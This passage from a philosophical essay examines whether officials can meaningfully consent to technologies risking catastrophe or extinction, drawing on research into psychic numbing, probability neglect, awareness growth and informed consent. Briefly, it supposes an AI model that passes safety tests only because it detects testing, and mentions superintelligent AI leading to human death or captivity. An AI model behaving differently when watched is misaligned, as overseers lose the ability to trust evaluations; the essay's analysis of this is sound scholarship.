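Brain scans offer a little more support for limited capacity. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (Ye, Heldmann and colleagues, 2020) found that brain areas involved in empathy were more active when an event happened to one person than to many, even if the event was emotionally neutral. People have no reason to suppress their feelings about a neutral event, so a limit on how many points of view a person can take at once would explain the result better. That limit might not explain why people give less money, though.

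### Which claim survives

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), which measured spending and brain activity in the same 25 people. Participants first imagined that they were British ministers who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. For projects in Britain, they gave an average of £13,175 to save one life, £2,972 per life to save five and £721 per life to save thirty-two. Spending per life fell steeply, but total spending rose from about £13,000 to £15,000 to £23,000.

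For the largest British project, which would save 10,812 people, participants gave about £7 per life. The budget allowed at most about £9 per life, so the figure could not have been much higher. This limit matters much less for the small groups, since only two or three of the 25 participants spent the full budget on any of them.

The same people then lay in a scanner and read headlines about real people in danger. Their brain responses fell as the number of British lives at risk grew. For people abroad, the responses were low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for the largest. Responses to possible losses of money in a lottery rose with the amount. So the participants would spend more to save larger groups even though their brains responded less to them. The study was small, and brain activity is only an indirect sign of feeling, but it suggests that a weaker response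 to a large number of lives need not lead someone to value saving them less.

An overseer should probably feel something closer to fear than to charity. In an experiment from *The Risks We Dread*, people in Germany were more afraid of a risk that would kill 100 people in their own country than of one that would kill 10, but raising the number to 1,000 did not make them more afraid. When the people at risk lived in Egypt, participants' fear was low and about the same at all three numbers.

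This evidence roughly supports the claim that the value people place on lives rises ever more slowly as the number of lives grows, though the rise depends heavily on how the question is asked. The claim that feelings stay flat is too strong in general, but it fits some feelings over some ranges, such as fear of disasters that kill more than about a hundred people. The claim that value falls does not hold as a general rule, and compassion rose slightly in the much larger repeat of the Darfur experiment. Support for a fall is strongest when people see one charity appeal at a time.

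If "adequately" means feeling an outcome in proportion to its size, premise 4 holds even if value does not fall as the number of lives grows, because even the most favourable results come nowhere near eight billion times the feeling for one death. But the same research weakens premise 3 on that reading, because it suggests that people can understand the size of an outcome without feeling it in proportion. People who cannot feel the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 deaths can still rank them correctly when they see both numbers, and can judge wars almost in proportion to the deaths when they see deaths per day.

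### Does extinction seem uniquely bad?

None of the experiments described so far involved a risk to all of humanity, but Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about human extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Their 2,507 participants came from the general public in Britain and the United States and from the University of Oxford. In an initial survey of Americans, only 78% called human extinction bad.

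The main experiments used a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. Parfit would have chosen it because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's future.

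Only 23% of the British and 19% of the American participants who answered this second question agreed with him. Schubert and colleagues then changed the question in several ways.

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
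| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% in the original version to 77% when survival led to a wonderful future. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction their most important cause, and gave 31 of them the original version. Twenty-eight of the 31 ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and 24 of those 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad.

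Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future because they feel strongly for the victims. The version of the study about zebras supports this, since people presumably feel less for dying zebras and so can think more about the loss of the species.

If they are right, numbness is not the main problem here. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and the second would kill only 1.6 billion more. Someone whose feelings were exactly proportional to the number of deaths, and who cared about nothing else, would say the first difference was four times as large. So the typical answer doesn't show that people are insensitive to the number of deaths.

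The majority answer is not necessarily a mistake. Someone may think that people who never exist lose nothing, and that extinction is bad because of the deaths it involves. Half of the British participants gave the majority answer even after the reminder, and some of them may have held this view. Others seem not to have thought about the future until the reminder mentioned it, since it told them nothing surprising, only that humanity could have a long future if some people survived and would have none if everybody died.

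An overseer who approves a 1% chance of extinction could overlook the fact that nobody would be born afterwards, even if she felt some dread about the deaths. Stronger feelings about the victims would not necessarily help her notice this.

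## Do feelings distort decisions about risk, and are officials any different?

Besides estimating how many people might die, an overseer has to judge how likely a catastrophe is and how useful the technology would be. Feelings affect these judgements too. People who like a technology tend to think it both safer and more useful than people who dislike it do.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) attributes this pattern to the affect heuristic. It proposes that people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about a thing, rather than weighing the evidence for each separately. This is quick, but it links two largely unrelated questions. If anything, actual risk and benefit should rise together, because people tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

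To test the idea, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. If these students relied more on feeling, their risk and benefit ratings should have been more strongly opposed. The average student's correlation between the two was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect looks larger across different students' ratings of the same item. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 among hurried students and 0.07 among the others.

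In a second experiment, 213 American students read a paragraph about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Students who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not discuss benefits. But across all the technologies, the paragraphs shifted the rating they were meant to change in only half of the trials. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of trials and the opposite way in 23%.

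In the experiment, paragraphs describing only benefits lowered the average risk ratings for all three technologies. So a developer might make an overseer less worried about a product by truthfully telling her how useful it will be. Her consent may well be valid on Millum and Bromwich's thin view, because the developer has hidden nothing, but it is in doubt on the demanding view, because she may now underestimate a risk she is supposed to understand.

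### Fear and probability

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the emotions people expect to feel later, such as regret, from those they feel while deciding, such as dread. Standard theories of choice can treat expected regret as one more consequence to weigh. But dread can make people act against their own assessment of a risk, as when a nervous traveller drives despite knowing that flying is safer.

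With the affect heuristic, feelings distort what a person believes about a risk. On the risk-as-feelings account, feelings may instead keep her from acting on a correct belief. A test of an overseer's understanding could reveal a distorted belief but would not reveal a failure to act on a correct one.

Fear is also a poor guide to how likely something is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median answers:

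| Possible outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the likely penalty as the unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the likely shock ($10) as the unlikely one ($7). If $10 is reasonable for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about ten cents. The figures don't show whether $7 is too high or $10 is too low, though $7 seems a lot to pay to avoid something that almost certainly won't happen.

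Hope can have a similar effect. Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when both were certain, but preferred the emotional one when the chance of winning was low. An overseer who is excited about a cure for cancer may therefore give too much weight to a small chance of getting one.

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on an outcome that arouses strong emotions and pay too little attention to how likely it is. His own experiment gives the idea only weak support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, the average payment rose by 173% among students who read a plain description of the cancer and by 81% among those who read a gruesome one. The difference was not statistically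 significant. A later paper, Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), reports a clearer result, in which the price people wanted for accepting a painful shock did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance of receiving it.

People can also neglect probability when they aren't frightened. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Many people treat a risk as zero when it falls below some threshold. In another study, people considered a 0.00000025 chance of dying on each car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

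Fear or indifference could therefore lead an overseer to treat a 1% chance of extinction like a 0.01% chance, though it is a hundred times as large. If the thought of extinction terrifies her, she may refuse either risk without asking which one she faces. If she feels little about it, she may ignore both because they seem small. Jonas was probably right that fear can help people notice what is at stake, but it doesn't help them estimate how likely they are to lose it.

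### Events that nobody has experienced

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants the probability. Outside the laboratory, people often learn how risky something is by doing it. Psychologists call the first kind of choice a decision from description and the second a decision from experience. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about the odds, and too little when they learn from their own experience.

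Part of the reason is that a small sample often misses rare events. Suppose a bag holds 99 white balls and one black one, and a woman draws a ball twenty times, putting it back each time. She has an 82% chance of never seeing the black ball, and if she doesn't see it, she may well act as though it isn't there. If she does see it, she will probably overestimate the risk, because one black ball in twenty draws suggests a 5% chance rather than 1%. Most people who learn this way will therefore underestimate the risk, and a few will greatly overestimate it.

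People also give more weight to recent experience than to older experience. Sunstein reports that people living on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as memories fade.

A town that has escaped flooding can learn from towns that have flooded. Nobody can learn about human extinction this way, because anyone who looks back will find that it has never happened, however large the risk has been.

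An overseer's own record can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose she has approved 300 products and none has caused a disaster. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, she would still have had a 74% chance of a clean record. Her record is weak evidence that the risk per product is below 0.1%, and even weaker evidence about the risk of a product unlike the others.

An official can learn about an unprecedented catastrophe only from descriptions, while her experience suggests that nothing very bad ever happens. This could explain, more simply than Dupuy's metaphysics does, why people may know that a catastrophe is possible and still not believe in it. It also suggests that experienced officials might find such a catastrophe harder to believe in than newcomers do, though I know of no test of that.

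### Students, experts and officials

The students in these experiments had never approved a dangerous technology, and training might make officials less prone to such mistakes. *The Affect Heuristic* describes a study of financial analysts that partly supports this. For familiar stocks, the analysts expected higher returns to come with higher risks, as standard finance theory predicts. For unfamiliar stocks, they tended to expect higher returns to come with lower risks, much as the students did with technologies. Their expertise seems to have helped only with stocks they already knew, which is discouraging for anyone who has to judge an unprecedented technology.

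The broadest comparison of officials with the public comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. In 2022 he collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that only 19 of his 162 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two groups after he corrected for the number of tests.

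Guntermann and Lenz confirmed this result but found a serious weakness in it. Most of the experimental treatments had no significant effect on either group, so we can't conclude from them that elites and the public respond in the same way. Only 28 treatments significantly affected the public, and elites responded differently to 43% of them. Of the 30 that significantly affected elites, the public responded differently to 63%. These percentages may exaggerate the gap, because a treatment is more likely to appear significant in one group when chance has inflated that group's response.

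After combining similar treatments, they had 90 comparisons between elites and the public, of which 24 concerned well-established psychological biases. Before correction for multiple tests, the two groups differed significantly in 5 of those 24, compared with 27 of the other 66. This is modest evidence that officials share the public's psychological biases even where their political responses differ.

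*Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* reports that academics and practitioners beat the public at forecasting which interventions would work. But officials can misjudge what the public thinks. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public, and found that the elites believed the public was more isolationist than it was. An overseer who relies on her own sense of what risks the public would accept could make a similar mistake.

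### Fifteen minutes to decide

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied a decision much closer to a real catastrophe. In their virtual-reality simulation, the participant plays the president of the United States, and early-warning systems report incoming nuclear missiles. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's research institute, IFSH in Hamburg, the president has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

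Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped to design the project, says that Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world* reports that Kütt told a journalist during that period that "most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond". Weiner added that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally under attack.

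The simulation is more realistic than a questionnaire, and some of its participants worked on policy. But Kütt gave no percentages in that remark and did not separate the professionals from the students. The remark also can't establish that emotion caused the escalation. The participants had three military options and very little time, and someone who believes in nuclear deterrence might choose to retaliate calmly. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, have deposited transcripts of the simulations and follow-up interviews, which should help other researchers examine the participants' reasons.

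Most overseers have months to decide about a new technology, so time pressure is much less relevant to them. The presentation of the options may matter more. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested this on 2,957 American adults, who read about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They chose between continuing the ground war and ending it with a nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in some versions and 2 million in others. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as expected American military deaths rose.

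The participants then saw both strikes alongside the ground war. Some people who were appalled by a strike that would kill thousands came to support it as a "lesser evil" when the other strike would kill millions. In the experiments on psychic numbing, joint evaluation usually made people more sensitive to the number of lives at stake, but here it made an atrocity seem moderate. A developer could use the same effect to win approval for a product with a 1% chance of causing extinction by comparing it with a rival's product that has a 10% chance. The comparison might be relevant if refusing the first product would lead to the second, but otherwise it doesn't help the overseer judge whether 1% is acceptable.

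None of these participants had to make the decision in office. Kertzer's comparison gives some reason to expect officials to behave similarly, but averages matter less when one person decides. According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the American president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch. Even if most officials would stay calm, the outcome would depend on whether the president did.

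### Is emotion a defect or a source of information?

Sunstein mostly treats emotion as a source of error. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), he argues that sensible law follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements of risk. When the public worries more than experts do about shark attacks or nuclear power, he thinks the public is often ignoring the probability of harm. A government that shares the public's fear may then spend heavily on a tiny risk and neglect a larger one.

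Slovic thinks ordinary people's judgments of risk often have a rationality of their own. They care whether a risk is voluntary, whether anyone can control it and whether it falls unfairly on some people, while experts tend to count deaths. Finucane, Slovic and their colleagues cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argues that feelings mark imagined outcomes as good or bad, and that people with certain kinds of brain damage make worse decisions because they lack these markers. If he is right, removing emotion altogether would make an overseer less competent.

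Sunstein and Slovic are each partly right. Feelings are unreliable evidence of probability, as the $7 and $10 answers illustrate. But a parent who is angry that someone put her children at risk without asking is responding to something real, which a count of expected deaths would leave out. Consent exists largely to protect people from being treated that way. Sunstein himself accepts that people reasonably care about suffering and about who bears a risk.

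His complaint about probability neglect is also weaker when nobody knows the probability. He accepts that people might then be wise to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. An overseer who focuses on extinction because she has no reliable estimate of its probability is not making the same mistake as someone who knows the chance is 1% and ignores that figure. But maximin, like Jonas's rule, is little help to her if refusing the technology could also end in extinction.

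An official should distrust her enthusiasm for a technology as well as her fear of it, because enthusiasm may lead her to underestimate the dangers while she believes she is being objective. She should check her estimate of the risk against evidence whether she is frightened or hopeful, and use both feelings to ask what she might gain or lose, and for whom.

The evidence from Damasio's patients gives premise 3 of the main argument only limited support, because the patients lack something much more basic than the ability to feel eight billion deaths in proportion. Someone with no feelings at all might be unable to judge what matters in a decision, and so unable to give meaningful approval. But an overseer who loves her children and resents unfairness has plenty of feeling to draw on, even if she cannot feel deaths on that scale in proportion.

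## Can anyone consent to outcomes that no one has thought of?

In the 1920s, an imported cactus called prickly pear was spreading across Australia, and the authorities released a moth that they hoped would eat it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use a simplified version of this story to introduce what they call limited awareness. Their conservationist considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but doesn't consider that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but the cane toads that Australia released in 1935 to eat beetles are now pests.

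Steele and Stefánsson define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision now, without more evidence or reflection. She may be unaware of it because nobody has the concept yet, as when early industrialists had no idea that they might warm the planet, or just because she is absent-minded. An overseer who can't picture extinction, or can't feel its size, can still list it as a possible outcome, but she can't list an outcome she is unaware of.

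### Why the list has to be complete

Written as a formula, an option's expected value, or expected utility, is:

EU(option) = P(s₁)U(s₁) + P(s₂)U(s₂) + … + P(sₙ)U(sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the outcomes, P is the probability of each, and U is its value. The probabilities have to add up to 1. If the conservationist is 90% sure that the moth will eat the cactus, the other 10% has to go to the possibility that it won't, which leaves nothing for outcomes involving the native plants. Leaving an outcome off the list therefore has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Since zero times any number is zero, even extinction would make no difference to her decision if she hadn't thought of it.

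The standard theory doesn't help people list the possible outcomes. As Steele and Stefánsson point out, people can apply it only once they have settled what could happen. Its rules are about consistency, and someone who lists very few outcomes can still be perfectly consistent.

### When the list grows

Ordinary learning shortens the list. A detective who rules out the butler shares the butler's probability among the remaining suspects, in proportion to how likely each already seemed. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the opposite should happen when someone discovers a new possibility. The new outcome takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the ratio between any two old probabilities stays the same. If A and B are old outcomes that can't both happen, and P⁺ is the probability after the discovery, then:

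P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose an overseer thinks a new technology has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of failing. Then a colleague points out a third possible outcome, a disaster, and the overseer gives it a 10% chance. The original two outcomes now share the remaining 90%. The chance that the technology works falls to 0.9 × 70% = 63%, and the chance that it fails falls to 0.9 × 30% = 27%, so the ratio between them is still 7 to 3.

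Her decision may reverse even though the ratio hasn't changed. If success has a utility of 100, failure −50 and the disaster −1,000, the technology's expected utility was 70 − 15 = 55 before the discovery and is 63 − 13.5 − 100 = −50.5 afterwards. The rule determines how the old outcomes share the remaining probability, but not the 10% she gives the disaster.

Karni and Vierø think people can still learn something from their old picture of the world after a surprise. Columbus presumably allowed for shipwreck and for having to turn back, but not for a new continent. Finding one gave him no obvious reason to change his mind about whether shipwreck was more likely than turning back.

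Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, which comes from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion 50% each. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 10%, Karni and Vierø's rule leaves heads and the lion with 45% each. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 50% and the lion should fall to 40%.

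In another of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning his surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. He had already considered that the two might just be warm friends, and an affair now seems less likely relative to that explanation, because what he saw is no longer good evidence of an affair.

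An overseer could easily find herself in the same position. Suppose a new AI model passes every safety test, so she thinks it is much more likely to be safe than dangerous. Then she learns that a model might behave well only because it can tell when people are testing it. She can't just give this new possibility 10% and shrink her old estimates in proportion, because the tests were her reason for thinking the model was more likely to be safe.

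Steele and Stefánsson accept that the old ratio stays the same when a discovery has no bearing on which of two outcomes is likelier, but they say this is true almost by definition. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since extended the original model to include discoveries that rule out some old possibilities. But an overseer can't tell in advance what sort of discovery is coming, so she can't say how much it would change her assessment.

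### Leaving room for "something else"

An overseer can at least reserve some probability for outcomes she has missed. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which could involve putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nobody has tried it at anything near the necessary scale, and most of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can list, but still refuse because there may be others she hasn't thought of.

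They call her reserve a "subjective catch-all". It covers the possibilities she suspects she has missed. They doubt anyone could make sense of a catch-all that covered every possibility she has in fact missed. The philosopher de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks catch-alls are less troublesome and fit well into orthodox Bayesian reasoning. On either view, an overseer who suspects that her list has gaps shouldn't give all her probability to the outcomes she can name.

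She can base the size of the reserve on experience. If 4 out of 20 comparable technologies had serious effects that nobody predicted, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate. Steele and Stefánsson add a consistency check. If she expects that learning what the missing outcome is would lead her, on average, to assign it a probability of 30%, she should assign it 30% now.

It is much harder to say how good or bad the missing outcome would be, because "something else" could be a mild rash or the end of the world. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, let the value express how a person feels about the unknown. They imagine two drugs for the same condition, one familiar and one newly approved, either of which might have unforeseen side effects. A patient who finds the unknown exciting gives those side effects a higher value than a patient who fears it, so the two might choose differently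 on the same evidence. Steele and Stefánsson think people can do better by using what they already know. If the unforeseen effects of major technologies have mostly been bad, the policymaker should give her reserve a negative value.

That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how negative the value should be. Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 80% and an average value of 50, so they contribute 40 to the expected utility. The reserve has the other 20%, and refusing the technology is worth 0. The overseer should approve if the reserve is worth more than −200 and refuse if it is worth less. One official might value it at −100 and approve, and another at −300 and refuse. Past surprises can't show which of them is right, because none was as bad as extinction.

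Steele and Stefánsson also explain how to infer from someone's choices the value she places on the reserve. This method could show that the second official is more worried than the first, but not whether she should be.

An overseer could instead divide the reserve by how bad the outcomes would be. "Everyone dies, in a way nobody has thought of" specifies the outcome but not the cause. People often use vague entries like this. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies. The difficulty is then assigning a probability, which the record of past technologies can't supply.

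Dividing the reserve this way weakens premise 4 of the main argument. If representing an outcome adequately means only having it in mind and getting the main facts right, an overseer can represent extinction by an unknown route, but not an outcome that fits none of her categories. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans "could not have dreamed of", and notes that this is why no human can give an example. But the results of those options might still be familiar, such as death or captivity.

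### What a "yes" to the unknown permits

A participant who accepts a drug's unknown risks gives a general permission, and such permissions have limits. A homeowner who tells a builder to do "whatever else needs doing" hasn't agreed to let him demolish the house. Similarly, someone who signs a form that lists headaches, nausea and "other effects not yet known" probably expects the other effects to be about as serious as those listed. A developer who wants permission for unknown effects, however serious, would have to say so, and many people would then refuse.

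Sometimes nobody suspects a risk. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. A patient who agreed to treatment there had not consented to that danger, yet it seems wrong to say that the doctors violated her rights. On the thin view of understanding, her consent to the treatment was valid because nobody had controlled her decision by hiding something from her. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous.

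Even if Taylor is right, a patient can make a decision that is entirely their own without giving permission for everything that follows from it. The doctors are excused because they had no idea the bowls were dangerous. A developer who suspects that a product could do terrible things, but can't say which, doesn't have that excuse.

### Systems whose behaviour nobody can know

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can consent to advanced AI. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the first step of his argument, that people can't consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. If they could, they could choose actions as well as the system does, so it wouldn't be smarter than they are. According to *Scientific American*, he argued in 2022 that people can't predict the future actions of much weaker systems either.

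Yampolskiy has said in interviews that people can't consent to a system if nobody can tell them what it will do. Because experiments on human beings require consent, he thinks releasing such a system amounts to an unethical experiment on everyone.

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't fully support this conclusion. A beginner can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that she will lose, so she knows what she is agreeing to if she plays for money. Likewise, if people knew that an AI system's goal was to help them and that it was very good at this, they could predict roughly how things would turn out without predicting each action. His argument is much stronger if they can't be sure of the system's goals.

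People can consent to marriage even though nobody knows what a spouse will do in thirty years, so unpredictability alone doesn't make consent impossible. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (Steinberg, 2024) makes a more general version of this point. People who accept the terms of an AI service that can change how it works over time cannot know what they are agreeing to for the future. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and accepts that it makes informed consent to certain kinds of AI impossible. But he argues that radical ignorance also exists in other areas of life where people do seem able to consent, and he explains this by the institutions around the decision. In his view, a person's consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if it is given under conditions that protect her autonomy.

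Marriage shows how people might consent to outcomes that no one has thought of. In most countries, the law forbids violence between spouses, lets either of them leave and divides their property if they part. A bride doesn't have to predict every quarrel, because she keeps the power to respond. Users of an AI service would have some of the same power if they had the right to be told about changes and to cancel.

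The legal scholars Pozen and Levinson (2026) distinguish strategies that strengthen consent from strategies that accommodate its failure. Telling users about a change before it happens can strengthen their consent. Compensating them for an injury nobody foresaw is fairer than leaving them with nothing, but it doesn't mean they agreed to the injury.

Steinberg's reply is a good answer to the claim that radical ignorance always rules out consent. It is less helpful with the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, because people have to survive to leave, complain or claim compensation. The institutions would have to protect them beforehand, against something the institutions' designers haven't thought of either.

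### Broad consent in biobanks

In medicine, people who give tissue or data to a biobank under broad consent agree to future research that nobody has planned yet. UK Biobank, which has about half a million volunteers, works this way. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) calls broad consent efficient but warns that it can undermine people's autonomy by telling them too little about later uses. It recommends combining broad consent with measures to reduce the risks and keeping participants informed over time.

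Nobody knows about a particular study when a donor signs, but the donor doesn't have to foresee it because other people will examine it before it begins. A scientist with a new idea has to describe it in an application, reviewers can turn it down, and donors who dislike the direction of the research can withdraw.

Reviewers get no chance to stop a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, because nobody asks them to approve it, and the first sign of trouble may be the harm itself. People also can't withdraw from an irreversible catastrophe once it has begun, whereas a donor who changes her mind can stop new research on her samples.

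The comparison also fails because a biobank donor decides mainly about her own body and privacy, although her DNA also reveals something about her relatives, who may not have agreed to anything. An overseer who approves a dangerous technology puts millions of other people's lives at risk, and she cannot give broad consent on their behalf just by giving her own.

A developer could make the two cases more alike by releasing a technology in stages and asking for approval of each new ability. That would work only if reviewers noticed the abilities before the public encountered them, which AI companies' testers have often failed to do.

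### Outcomes that somebody had thought of

Outcomes that "nobody thought of" are often just outcomes that the person deciding didn't think of. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Participants read about an everyday situation involving a fictional chatbot, such as asking it for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. About half read only the situation and then described something that could "go wrong".

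In their answers, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which a chatbot makes things up. They rarely mentioned malicious use, developers' misuse of data or uses that nobody had anticipated, even though the researchers had written some of the situations with these failures in mind.

The other participants read the same situations with the failure included and said how likely it was. They tended to think failures in how people use AI were more likely than other failures. For example, everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays called it very likely. So the failures people found most believable were not the ones that came to mind most often.

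The survey is limited in that 93% of participants already used generative AI. Most of the situations also asked them to imagine being the user, which may have made them less likely to think of users as the source of the harm.

The researchers took their failures from an existing catalogue, so anyone who missed one could have learned about it in a sentence or two. This kind of unawareness is a reason to improve disclosure, but it doesn't suggest that consent is impossible. Disclosure can't cover a failure that no one has catalogued, and it isn't always clear which failures those are. An expert who checked the situations for Li and colleagues was unsure when any use of such a general-purpose tool counts as "unanticipated".

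An organisation may also fail to act on a possibility that some of its members have considered. In 2002, Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, said she didn't think anybody could have predicted that terrorists would fly hijacked planes into the World Trade Center. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the most important failure "was one of imagination".

Yet the commission's own report shows that several people had imagined something similar. In 1995, a man in police custody in the Philippines described an idea for crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. American military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner would hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. In 1999, aviation security officials judged suicide hijackings unlikely because dead hijackers couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners. In Tom Clancy's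 1994 novel *Debt of Honor*, a pilot flies an airliner into the US Capitol.

The general type of attack was therefore imagined and discounted, although officials didn't know the particular plot. "Failure of imagination" is a fair description if it means that they didn't take the idea seriously enough to work out how such an attack might happen and how to prevent it, but it can wrongly suggest that nobody had thought of it. Hindsight makes officials look worse than they were, because they had also heard about many threats that came to nothing and couldn't prepare equally for all of them.

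Even with yellow fever in Panama, someone had thought of how the disease spread. In 1881, the year the French began work on the canal, the Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay proposed that mosquitoes carried it, but hardly anyone believed him for about twenty years.

An overseer who has heard of a possible catastrophe and dismissed it is still aware of it, but she may be underestimating its probability. Other people can challenge her estimate before she signs off. To persuade her, they would need evidence that the catastrophe could really happen, because she has already dismissed the mere possibility.

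## Do vivid depictions help people judge a catastrophe?

An official who has dismissed a catastrophe as unrealistic might change her mind if she saw it depicted. Anders hoped art could stretch people's imaginations, and others have since made films, photographs and virtual-reality simulations of disasters with a similar aim.

### Four effects of a depiction

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to license a virus laboratory, and the week before she watches a film about a pandemic that began with a laboratory leak. The film might change four things:

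- how close the catastrophe feels to her, in time, in place, or in the kind of people it happens to;
- how likely she thinks it is;
- how bad she thinks it would be;
- how well her judgements track real differences, so that she takes a likelier or larger catastrophe more seriously than a less likely or smaller one.

Psychologists call the feeling of remoteness "psychological distance". Many of them treat low likelihood as one kind of distance, but separating likelihood from the feeling of remoteness is useful here because only an estimate of likelihood can be right or wrong.

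Only the fourth effect makes her consent better informed. If the film doubles her estimate of every risk, she will be no better at telling a dangerous laboratory from a safe one. Her new estimates will be more accurate only if she had been underestimating the risks, and she can't learn from the film whether she had.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Carter did win, but imagining his victory gave students no evidence that he would.

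In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. But the two groups' predictions of its wins and losses did not differ, so the effect doesn't always appear.

Carroll attributes the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. This usually works fairly well, since common events are easy to picture. But a film can make an event easy to picture without making it more common.

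Imagining something can also affect what people do. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it, according to *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985).

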